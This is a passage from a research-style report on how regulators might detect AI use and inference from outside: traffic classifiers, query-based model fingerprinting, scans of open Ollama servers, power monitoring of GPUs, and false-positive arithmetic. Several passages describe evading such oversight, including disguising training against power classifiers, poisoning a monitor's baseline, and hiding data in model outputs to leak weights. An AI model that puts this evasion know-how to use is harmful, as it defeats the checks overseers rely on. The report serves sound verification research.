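An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, and between calls it may search the web, download files or run code. Nguyen and colleagues gave a coding agent one instruction, which led to 24 prompts over 15 minutes. The traffic included bulk downloads, orderly exchanges with the model and highly irregular bursts. The researchers left this kind of traffic out of their mathematical model because it was too complex.

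Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded a larger collection of 3,114 agent runs. These produced 276,417 flows, or about 89 per run, which shows how much traffic there is to separate. To label the stages of each task, they had to match the packets to the agent's own logs, which an outside observer would not have.

Requests to different models can also overlap. An agent might ask a large model to plan the work while a smaller one summarises documents. If all the requests share a connection, the observer sees a single sequence of packets whose pace reflects more than one model. The September benchmark recorded teams of agents, but they all used the same small Llama model because the aim was to recognise their tasks, so it does not show how well a classifier could separate several models.

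The agent software doesn't reliably identify the model either. Li and colleagues show a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, used a DeepSeek model. An inspector who recognised Claude Code and assumed the model was Claude would have been wrong.

### Questioning the model directly

If an inspector can type questions into a service, the answers are better evidence of which model it uses than its network traffic is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a method for identifying the model that usually needs three to eight questions. Under the Chinese filing rules, the regulator could use this method to check whether a public app relies on a registered model, without access to the app's server or network traffic.

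Asking a model for its name is unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues found that SOLAR, an open-weight model, gave its name as GPT-3 and OpenChat gave its name as ChatGPT, probably because they were trained on text generated by OpenAI's models. An app's operator can also instruct the model to give a false name. LLMmap therefore sends the model varied prompts and uses a classifier to compare its answers with those of known models. Some prompts ask who created the model, some are harmful requests that show how it words a refusal, and others mix languages or raise a controversial subject.

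The team tested 42 model versions under a range of hidden instructions and settings, using different instructions and settings for training and testing. The classifier identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% of the time with three.

Unlike the traffic studies of models, LLMmap also includes tests with models that were not in the training data:

| Situation | Average accuracy |
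|---|---|
| The model was in the training data of the standard classifier | 95.3% |
| The same, with a version designed to accept new models | 91% |
| The model was not in the training data, but its fingerprint was later added to the database | 81.2% |
| The classifier had to decide whether a model was missing from the database | Over 82% |

The third situation is the most relevant to a regulator, who could add each new model as it came out without retraining the whole system. At 81.2% accuracy, many identifications would still be wrong, so a regulator would need to repeat the test and look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

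An operator can also try to prevent identification by changing the model's answers. Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that replaces answers that mention the model's identity or refuse a harmful request. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but accuracy recovered when the researchers switched to other types of questions. They argue that a complete defence would be hard to build without making the service less useful, because even everyday requests reveal something about a model if there are enough of them.

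Newer methods need even less text. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asks a model for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Different models give different numbers most often, and the pattern of answers serves as the fingerprint. Bruckner found that one service, sold as a company's own flagship model, gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. A regulator could use such a result to question what a provider says about its model.

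*AgentProv* (2026) warns that a text-based test can wrongly indicate that a provider substituted another model if instructions added by the provider change the wording of the answers enough. These tests also have little to examine when a model calls a tool, because many services then discard the text and return only a structured command.

The main limitation is access. A regulator can question a public chatbot, but the contract program runs inside a company, so an inspector would need the company's cooperation or legal authority to query the program. Pasquini and colleagues say that anyone using LLMmap should first get explicit permission from the application's owner. Even with permission, the answers identify only the model in use on the day of the inspection, not any model the company used earlier.

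## Can unregistered model servers and heavy inference be found from outside?

To enforce a register of large-scale inference, an inspector would have to find unregistered servers and then work out how much computing each one does. Internet-wide scans find thousands of model servers, but most of the models on them are small, and many owners probably left the servers open by accident. Working out the computing is harder, because a server's traffic depends heavily on what it sends and how it packages the data.

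### How a scan finds a model server

Each server program waits for connections on a default numbered port. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, uses port 11434. A scanner tries that port at all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet address system, and sends a short web request to every machine that accepts the connection. Ollama returns its version number in response to one request and the names of the installed models in response to another, so the scanner needs no classifier.

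Ollama has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but many tutorials tell users to change this setting so they can reach the model from another machine. The official version for Docker, a tool for packaging software, accepts connections from any network by default. In either case, anyone on the internet can use the model if no firewall blocks them.

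Several teams have counted these open servers. Xu, Li and colleagues scanned for them daily for a year in *Ollama in the Wild* (2026). *Silent Brothers* reports 293 days of scanning by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and Censys, a firm that maps the internet. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives a count for a single day. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (2025) uses data from Shodan, an existing index of internet-connected devices, rather than a new scan.

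| Study | Period | Servers found | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Published September 2025 | 1,139 | 214 answered with a live model |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100, or about 10,600 without likely decoys | About 1,500 answered a test question |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 in total | About 23,000 produced most of the observations |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 in total | 16,059 on the last day |

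The two largest figures are running totals. On an average day, Xu and colleagues found 13,254 open addresses, while about 775 new ones appeared and 761 disappeared. Of all the addresses, 26.4% showed up on only one day, and half on five days or fewer. The totals also count addresses rather than servers. A customer who restarts a rented machine may get a new address, and the same server would then be counted twice.

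Censys removed about half of the hosts from its list because they were probably honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. These hosts seemed to run an implausible number of services. More than 70% of the hosts on Amazon's main network had at least 49, while none at the German hosting company Hetzner had more than 26. An inspector who used the unfiltered list might have spent half their time investigating decoys.

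### What the list of models proves

A server's list of installed models doesn't prove that any of them has been used. Only 19% of the servers in Cisco's study responded with a live model, and the rest had none loaded. The list doesn't prove who installed the models either. Ollama's interface lets anyone who can reach it download, copy or delete models, so a stranger could have installed one. The owner could also give a model a misleading name.

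Most of these servers would be of little interest to a regulator of large-scale inference because they run small models. In Xu and colleagues' year of scans, the most common model was the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, a 271-megabyte download. In Censys's data, about 87% of running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, and only 0.35% took up more than 100. The servers running those largest models may be worth investigating, though a large model on an open server could still have only one user.

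The inspector would also have to find out who runs the server. Xu and colleagues could match 99.5% of the addresses to a network, but the network usually belongs to a hosting company or internet provider. Only 9% of the addresses had a published name on what looked like the operator's own domain. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16–19% of its hosts. The regulator would therefore often need the hosting company's customer records. A few companies could supply many of these records, since the ten largest providers accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations.

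Some of those providers are beyond a national regulator's reach. China had the most exposed servers, with just over 30% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study, according to The Hacker News (2026). The United States came second in the scans by Xu and colleagues.

### What scans miss

The daily scans covered one port on IPv4. Xu and colleagues note that the scans therefore miss servers behind a firewall, a login or a router that shares one public address among many computers. The scans also miss servers on other ports and those that use only IPv6, the newer addressing system, which has far too many addresses to try one by one.

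Censys checks all 65,535 ports, and more than 25% of the Ollama servers it found were not on the default port. Some were on neighbouring ports such as 11435, and Censys suspects their owners chose these to avoid notice.

Other model-serving programs are harder to recognise by port. Cisco says vLLM, a common choice for serving many users at once, uses port 8000 by default, a port that plenty of unrelated web software also uses. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their Ollama results to vLLM, because the programs differ in their default settings and how people install them.

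A company that sells access to a model would normally serve it over an encrypted connection and require a key. A scanner without a key may still find a clue in the server's error messages. Cisco found that 89% of the endpoints it discovered used the same web paths as OpenAI's API, such as `v1/chat/completions`. If a server returns "unauthorised" at that path but "not found" at a made-up one, it may be serving a model. But the operator can easily remove this clue by returning the same error for every path.

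These gaps make scanning a poor way to enforce a register. Cisco, like Xu and colleagues, advises putting model servers behind a login or a private network for security, and doing so also hides them from most scans. The counts are therefore a lower limit on the number of model servers and probably leave out most of the large commercial ones.

### The bandwidth of 10,000 tokens a second

If the inspector has found a server and its hosting company agrees to measure the server's outgoing traffic, the inspector might try to estimate the number of tokens from the number of bytes.

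Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that streaming adds about 200 bytes to each token, because an API wraps every piece of text in a structured message. They assume one token per message, which they treat as the upper bound. At 10,000 tokens a second, the server would send

10,000 × 200 bytes = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 megabytes, a second

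There are eight bits in a byte, so this is 16 megabits a second, about the same as one high-resolution video stream. Cankaya and colleagues assume, in a calculation about a large cluster, that each GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, five GPUs could produce all 10,000 tokens a second.

Two traffic studies allow only an indirect check of the 200-byte figure, because neither measured bytes per token. In the recordings by Nguyen and colleagues, the median gap between bursts of text was 10 milliseconds, or roughly 100 bursts a second. If each burst held one token and took up 200 bytes, a single answer would arrive at 160 kilobits a second. That is about half the median of 338 kilobits a second that Cisco reported for AI inference flows, according to *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026), which is close enough to make 200 bytes plausible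 for streamed text. A typical AI answer is slow compared with ordinary web traffic, for which Cisco's median was 3,803 kilobits a second.

The other study suggests far fewer bytes per token. Koneva and colleagues measured an average of 7,593 bytes for a mathematics question and its answer. At 200 bytes per token, that would be enough for only 38 tokens, and a worked solution usually takes more. If the answers averaged 150 tokens, which is a guess, the exchange would come to about 50 bytes per token. The answers probably arrived in one piece, so they needed the packaging only once.

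| How the text travels | Bytes per token | Traffic at 10,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English text with no packaging | About 4 | 0.32 megabits a second |
| The average exchange in the study by Koneva and colleagues, if answers had 150 tokens | About 50 | 4 megabits a second |
| Streamed, one token per message | About 200 | 16 megabits a second |

The chips generate the same number of tokens in each case, but the traffic varies fiftyfold. A developer can cause much of that variation by changing one API setting.

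Even very large clusters need not send an extraordinary amount of data. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 200 bytes to send, the roughly 760 H100s at the American rule's threshold would send about 2.4 gigabits a second. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would send 640 gigabits a second. That would need seven 100-gigabit links, and Cankaya and colleagues call links of that size typical at the edge of a data centre.

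### Why volume says little about computing

Even an exact token count would not be enough to work out how much computing took place, because a large model can need fifty times as many operations per token as a small one. Much of the computing also does not show up in the traffic.

A model has to process the text it reads as well as the text it writes. Suppose one customer uploads a 20,000-token contract and asks whether it contains a certain clause, and another asks for a 20,000-token story. The two requests take roughly the same number of operations, but the server answers the first with a "yes" of a few hundred bytes and streams about 4 megabytes for the story. Measuring uploads as well would help account for the contract, but not for the long intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer, since a service need not send that text to the customer.

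Images distort the comparison in the other direction, because one 2-megabyte picture takes as many bytes as 10,000 streamed tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found that text tasks moved far less data than image tasks. The share of bytes sent to the user ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the task and its stage, so the ratio of uploads to downloads does not reliably identify a model server either.

The size of a site's internet connection is not much help in detecting heavy inference. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of server racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, and that memory speed would limit them before the network did. An operator could therefore run a very large model in an ordinary server room without an unusual connection.

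Heavy outgoing traffic may be a sign that a server has many users, but a server can also do heavy computing while sending out very little. A model used only on site may send nothing to the internet provider. A software company's AI agents could write and test code on the company's own servers for weeks and send out only the finished program.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Some researchers want to put monitoring equipment inside data centres instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. The operator would declare what it runs, and inspectors would check that the declaration was true and complete. The technical options are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and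 sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues say many of these technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. Using them would also require the operator's consent or a legal right of entry.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world, after the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. For each batch of data, it would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator would keep the data. The inspectors could then pick some hashes at random and demand the matching records. A secure facility would check those records by rerunning the computation.

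The inspectors would not have to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time. This is a much stronger use of traffic than guessing from packet sizes, because the inspectors can eventually check the content.

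The device is still a design that nobody has tested in hardware, and it works only if the data centre has no other way to communicate. Hidden computing could also go on inside the data centre as long as the results stayed there. An operator could also hide information in the wording of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The leak would be a tiny fraction of the cluster's 640 gigabits of ordinary traffic.

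### Telling training from inference

Most experiments so far try to detect training, because many proposed agreements would restrict training but allow inference. Inference only runs the model forwards, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. It then updates the parameters. These extra steps change how much power the chip draws from moment to moment.

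Traffic between chips might also help, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that both training and inference can spread work across the chips in a server. It also calls the number of chips in use a poor test, since an operator could split one large job into many small ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests training classifiers on measurements from chips or network switches.

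The chip's own sensors are the easiest source of such measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across nine types of GPU, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. When they tested 20 ways of disguising training, accuracy fell to 43% on the hardest, which mixed a light form of training with ordinary inference. An operator who controls the software could also report false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will have protections against this.

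An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The parameter update was especially easy to recognise because it causes a brief dip in power.

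Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which again mixed a light form of training with inference. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% compared with full training of the same model. The results are impressive for one GPU, but someone would have to fit and guard a probe on every chip or group of chips.

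Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the GPU's supply current while it does the work its operator has declared, and later looks for anything that differs from that record. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, after a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs with a monitor each would produce about 114 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well.

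The operator can defeat this monitor by hiding training in the first recordings, which are meant to contain only permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a sample of permitted work would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training to a sample of 340 made training just over 5% of the total and raised the threshold to the level of training. The monitor then missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms to warn the inspector. An inspector would therefore have to be sure what the GPU was doing during the first recordings, which is what the monitor is meant to establish.

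A meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their combined power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the meter took at least two readings a second.

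The most effective disguise, which greatly varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

The building-level results are the least certain because all the power data was simulated. In the simulation, the main training run accounts for 90% of the AI work's peak power, so the results don't show whether the method would find a small run in a busy data centre. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can also cause false detections.

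These monitors would be most useful for enforcing a limit on training. For a register of inference, they could help regulators check that a site declared as idle or as doing scientific computing was not running models. They would not show which model a site was running or who was using it.

### Power and chip records

Electricity use indicates the amount of computing better than internet traffic does, because a working chip draws power whether or not its output leaves the building. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, one chip's board uses up to about 1.1 kilowatts. At that rate, the five chips that might produce 10,000 tokens a second would use about 5.5 kilowatts, less than many home car chargers, so an electricity company would have no reason to notice them. The 760 chips at the American threshold would use more than 800 kilowatts before cooling, which would stand out in an office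 building but not in a factory.

Electricity bills do not show what the power was used for. Monthly totals and half-hourly readings are also too coarse to show the repeated rise and fall in power use during training, so a regulator would need a meter that takes readings more often to look for it.

Records of chip sales show how much computing an organisation could do, even on servers with no outside connection, and they are the natural evidence if a rule counts chips. But chips can change owners or move to another site, and Rahman and Tajdari point out that registering and locating them is not enough if the regulator doesn't know what they are used for. To find undeclared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work, with satellite images as a less reliable supplement. Satellite images would be little help in finding the handful of racks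 that can run a trillion-parameter model.

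## How many organisations would be flagged wrongly?

Suppose a government forbids companies to use an AI service and monitors 100,000 organisations to find violations. Its classifier flags 95% of the organisations that use the service (its recall) and 1% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). Even with these rates, most of the flags will be wrong if few of the organisations use the service.

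### From error rates to wrong flags

Let N be the number of organisations, p the base rate (the share that really use the service), r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then Np organisations use the service, and the classifier flags rNp of them. The other N(1 − p) do not use it, and the classifier flags fN(1 − p) of those. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore

rNp / (rNp + fN(1 − p)) = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

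N cancels out, so monitoring more organisations doesn't change the precision. It only multiplies the number of wrong flags.

| Share of the 100,000 that use the service | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The number of wrong flags hardly changes, because most organisations are innocent in all three cases, but the number of correct flags falls with the base rate. As more companies comply with a ban, a larger share of the flags will therefore be false.

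Better recall would barely improve precision. A classifier that caught all 100 violators in the last row would still wrongly flag 999 organisations. To reach 90% precision in that row, the regulator would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 9,500, nearly a hundred times lower than the rate used there.

Showing that a classifier is that good would also take a large test. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n innocent organisations, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence when n is large). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 innocent organisations without a false alarm. Canale and Soulis's detector raised no false alarms on nine harmless programs, but a detector with a false-positive rate of 28% would do the same one time in twenty.

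The regulator usually doesn't know the base rate, and the number of flags is a poor guide to it. If s is the share of organisations flagged, the formula for the base rate is

p = (s − f) / (r − f)

With 1,094 flags and the error rates above, this gives an estimated 0.1% of organisations using the service. But a true false-positive rate of 1.094% instead of 1% would produce the same 1,094 flags even if nobody used the service.

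The same classifier is much more useful when the regulator already has reason to suspect an organisation. Suppose the regulator applies it only to 200 organisations that employees have complained about, and 30% of those organisations use the service. The classifier would flag 57 of the 60 violators and one or two of the 140 innocent organisations, for a precision of about 98%.

### Ten false flags a day

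Classifiers usually label flows rather than organisations. The student devices in the New York University study averaged roughly 6,400 flows a day each, so a small office with about 16 such devices would produce 100,000. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 flows that don't come from the AI service or model it is meant to detect, an office that doesn't use that service or model would still get about ten false flags a day.

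If the regulator treated one flagged flow as enough, it would accuse nearly everyone. The chance that an innocent organisation of this size gets through a day without a false flag is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

Only about five in 100,000 such organisations would escape.

To avoid acting on a few false flags, the regulator could act only when an organisation has at least 30 flags in a day. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely, an innocent organisation that averages ten flags a day will almost never reach 30. Among 100,000 such organisations, one would reach it about every 40 days. An organisation that connects to the forbidden service 100 times a day would average about 105 flags and easily exceed the threshold. One that connects 15 times a day would average about 24 and usually stay below it.

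The threshold also has to depend on the company's size. A company with a million flows a day would get about 100 false flags a day even if nobody there used the service, so it would exceed a threshold of 30 every day. Raising the threshold for large companies avoids this, but makes it harder to detect use by only a few employees.

### When the same error repeats

Repetition can work just as well for whole organisations, provided the errors are independent. In the case where 0.1% of organisations use the service, a regulator that required a flag on each of three days would expect 0.1 wrong accusations in total, because the chance of three false flags in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. It would still catch about 86 of the 100 violators.

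But real errors often have a lasting cause. Suppose 900 of the original 999 wrong flags came from a single backup program whose traffic resembles the forbidden service's. The same companies will run the program again the next day, and the classifier will make the same mistake. After three days, the regulator has about 86 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so its precision is still 9%. The regulator may also be more confident in the list, because every organisation on it has been flagged three times.

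Canale and Soulis tested "behavioural twins", programs that rules based on behaviour alone mistook for AI agents. If a company ran one of these programs every night, those rules would wrongly flag it every night.

Thousands of companies use the same office software, so one update could also produce thousands of false flags on the same morning. The Czech researchers saw something similar when a larger certificate on Google's servers made their classifiers worse at recognising Google's services.

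Solving this problem takes a different kind of evidence, because more flags of the same kind don't help. An inspector could look up the server's address or ask the company which program opened the connection. If it was the backup program, the regulator can exempt that program's traffic everywhere, though anyone who knows about the exemption could then try to imitate the program.

### Why laboratory scores are too high

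The examples so far assume that the regulator knows its error rates. It would probably take them from published tests, which tend to be too favourable.

One reason is that the test data is old. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of sessions in ISCXVPN2016, a standard dataset for testing VPN recognition, were unencrypted. The figure was 89.3% for a similar dataset of traffic from Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the researchers looked for a few standard encryption protocols and could have missed an app that used its own. Even so, the data differs greatly from current web traffic, since more than 93% of the pages people opened in Chrome in October 2024 were encrypted.

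Another reason is that classifiers learn the wrong things. TCP numbers the bytes of each connection from a random starting point, so packets from one connection have similar numbers. If researchers put some of those packets in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier can recognise the connection without learning anything about the service. According to *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), a classifier can also do well on the ISCX VPN data by recognising port and protocol combinations that occur with only one application, without learning much about that application's traffic.

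To measure the effect, Wickramasinghe and colleagues replaced such fields with random values and retrained two leading classifiers. Average accuracy fell from 91% to 59% for ET-BERT and from 93% to 68% for YaTC. They also tested whether a neural network can find patterns in the encrypted text itself. In one test with ten websites, YaTC was right 30% of the time when it saw only the encrypted parts of packets. Its accuracy was 31% when the researchers replaced those parts with random bytes of the same length, so it had evidently learned only from the length.

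Both classifiers are pretrained, which means they learn general patterns from unlabelled traffic before they learn a particular task. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites earlier findings that pretrained classifiers lose much of their advantage over simple ones once researchers remove the shortcuts. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that accuracy typically falls by more than 20 percentage points in such reassessments.

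Some of these "shortcuts" are good evidence for a regulator. In *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), removing strong identifiers such as addresses, or removing server names, lowered accuracy on all six datasets, while removing other suspect fields had mixed effects. But a score that depends on server addresses and names doesn't show how well the classifier would work when the address is shared and the name is hidden. The address of the user's own computer, however, helps in a test only because the same computer appears in the training data, so it is useless for an organisation that isn't in that data.

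Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Shortcut in Generalization*. They first divided the flows in the VPN dataset at random, so flows from one computer could appear in both the training and the test data. They then divided them again, this time putting all the flows that a computer had started in either the training data or the test data. The table gives the average F1 across the classes.

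| Classifier | Flows divided at random | Tested only on new computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| NetMamba (pretrained) | 72.6% | 23.6% |
| YaTC (pretrained) | 78.3% | 23.2% |

YaTC's lead over the simple classifier shrank from 28 points to 4. This test is the closest available match to a regulator that trains a classifier in its own laboratory and then uses it on unfamiliar companies. But the dataset is the same outdated one, so 23% is not a forecast for AI services. On a dataset of malware and ordinary traffic, YaTC's score fell less, from 99.1% to 75.2%.

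Yu and colleagues also found that erasing a field only after training can exaggerate how much a classifier depends on it. YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points on the malware data when they erased the addresses only after training, but recovered almost all of that when the addresses were erased before training as well. The masked test on ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini may have had the same problem.

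Changes in apps and devices lower accuracy further. *Respond to Change with Constancy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier designed to cope with such changes. Its F1 score was about 93% on app traffic similar to its training data, but about 75% when the test included changes over time and between devices.

None of these studies measured how often a classifier would flag an innocent organisation, so their scores can't go directly into the precision formula. But even a moderate decline in performance in the field could more than halve precision. Suppose 1% of 100,000 organisations use the forbidden service, and in the field recall falls from 95% to 85% while the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%. The regulator would correctly flag 850 organisations and wrongly flag 2,970, and precision would fall from 49% to 22%.

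### Tests on genuine Tor traffic

Some of the best evidence on how classifiers perform with real users comes from research on Tor. Tor sends traffic through a series of volunteers' servers, called relays, so an observer near the user cannot see the website's address or name and has to rely on packet patterns. Website fingerprinting is the attempt to recognise websites from these patterns. For years, researchers mostly tested it on visits they had automated themselves, and they reported very high scores.

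*Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) was the first study to test website fingerprinting on genuine Tor traffic. The researchers collected data at an exit relay, the last server in the chain, where the website's name can be visible. Real users visit a huge variety of websites, so this was also a true open-world test. Accuracy was above 95% when the classifier was set to detect five popular websites, but fell below 80% when it was set to detect 25.

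This result is more encouraging for a regulator than it first appears, because the list of forbidden AI services might well be as short as five. However, even with 95% accuracy, most flags can be false if visits to the listed websites are rare. Also, unlike a visit to a website, a conversation with an AI service can last for hours and produce many flows.

Jansen, Wails and Johnson later published GTT23, a much larger collection of genuine Tor traffic, in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024). They compared it with 28 earlier datasets and found common flaws in the artificial ones that made them a poor basis for conclusions about real users. No comparable public collection of organisations' AI traffic appears to exist.

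### Russia's VPN filter

The nearest precedent for classifying traffic on a national scale is Russia's effort to find and block VPNs. A 2019 law requires every telecoms operator there to install equipment that lets the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, filter traffic. The latest budget sets aside nearly 60 billion roubles for filtering over three years, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026).

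Roskomnadzor has also spent 2.27 billion roubles on filtering with machine learning, according to a government programme document that Forbes obtained (The Moscow Times, *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN*, 2026). Such a filter could combine packet sizes, intervals, the length of connections and the ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic to estimate the probability that a connection is a VPN, without decrypting it (Antipov, *Нейросеть решила, что вы используете VPN. И попробуйте теперь доказать обратное*, 2026). Researchers use much the same clues to recognise AI services. But Roskomnadzor has not disclosed who developed its system or how it works, so nobody outside can confirm that it uses these clues.

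In October 2026, Коммерсантъ's *Власти собирались выявлять VPN-сервисы с помощью ИИ* (2026) described a draft national plan for AI up to 2030. In it, Russia's digital ministry proposed using AI to make VPN blocking 95% effective and to analyse the signs of 70% of the VPN services that Russia blocks. The ministry told the newspaper that the current draft contained no such figures. A source familiar with the discussions said that agencies propose many measures that never go ahead, and that the traffic-analysis algorithms then in use were not AI. *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs* (Amir, 2026) reported that the filter has separate funding, so it did not depend on the target.

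Even if Russia had kept the target and met it, the figure would have been little help in estimating how often the filter flags traffic wrongly. It measures a kind of recall, the share of VPN services that the filter blocks. A filter that blocked every encrypted connection in the country would score 100%. Antipov notes that Roskomnadzor has published neither test results nor false-positive figures.

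Legitimate VPNs have been blocked, though it isn't clear that a classifier was responsible. Companies' encrypted tunnels began to fail in September 2026 as new restrictions blocked VPNs by whole address ranges, according to Antipov's *Меняете сервер? Поздно. Новые ограничения выбивают VPN целыми диапазонами* (2026). Blocking a range cuts off everyone in it, so these failures may have come from a crude list of addresses rather than from misread packet patterns, and no public count separates the two causes.

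Russia tries to prevent such mistakes with a list of corporate VPNs that Roskomnadzor should not block. The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва reports in *В России произошла одна из крупнейших за долгое время волн блокировок VPN* that services for evading the blocks got onto this list by posing as legitimate ones. The government then proposed stricter checks on hosting companies' addresses, and a wave of blocking disrupted more than 20 popular VPN services. A regulator that exempted certain software from AI monitoring could expect similar attempts to abuse the exemption.

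The comparison is imperfect because Russia wants to block connections, while a regulator of AI use wants to know who made them. A VPN protocol may also be easier to recognise than one chatbot among many web services. But even with a legal right to put equipment on every operator's network and a budget that few AI regulators will ever have, Russia has provided no public evidence of an acceptable false-positive rate.

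### Errors that cost an inquiry and errors that cost a penalty

How many wrong flags are acceptable depends on what the regulator does with them. Let q be the precision, B the benefit of acting against a real violator and H the harm of acting against an innocent organisation. Acting on a flag is worthwhile on average if qB > (1 − q)H, which means

q > H / (B + H)

The same list of flags can be a reasonable basis for sending letters but a terrible one for imposing fines, because a fine does more harm to a company that was flagged wrongly. Suppose, using invented units, that catching a violator has a benefit of 20. If the regulator starts with a letter that does 1 unit of harm to an innocent company, the precision needs to be above 1/21, or about 5%, so even the 9% in the worst case above would be enough. If it starts with a fine or a shutdown that does 200 units of harm, the precision needs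 to be above 91%, and none of the three cases clearly meets that. The law may also require more than a favourable average before it allows a penalty.

If each of the 1,094 flags in the worst case led to a one-day visit by one inspector, five inspectors would need about a year to make the visits and would find 95 violators. The innocent companies would have to search their records and perhaps reveal confidential ones, and their reputations might suffer if customers heard about the visits.

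A cheap second check before any visit would remove most of the wrong flags, if its errors have different causes from those of the first check. If the regulator asked each flagged organisation for its device logs, and this check also had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 90 correct flags and 10 wrong ones would remain. Precision would rise from 9% to 90%.

Automatic blocking cuts off a company's connection before anyone can make such a check, and penalties of this kind can take a long time to reverse. The Moscow Times' *Банки начали блокировать карты за использование VPN* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Alfa-Bank cut off a Russian customer's cards and online banking after he moved 74,000 roubles into his account and tried to send the money on. The bank's security system had recorded logins from several devices and regions. The customer explained that he used a VPN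 on two phones and a computer, which made him appear to be in different places.

This was a fraud check rather than a traffic classifier, and the bank had other grounds for suspicion, including nine cards on the account that the customer could not produce. The first court sided with the bank. In July 2026 a regional court overturned that ruling, finding that using a VPN did not show a breach of the bank's terms. The customer had also proved that the money was for his mother, who spent it on groceries. About seven months after the bank had cut him off, the court ordered it to restore his access and pay him 15,000 roubles.

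## What else would the inspection reveal about people and their work?

A regulator looking for forbidden AI use has to record the traffic of every organisation it monitors, including the many it never flags. To identify the model, it needs the size and timing of individual packets. Those measurements also carry information about what people asked and what the model answered.

### From packet sizes to text

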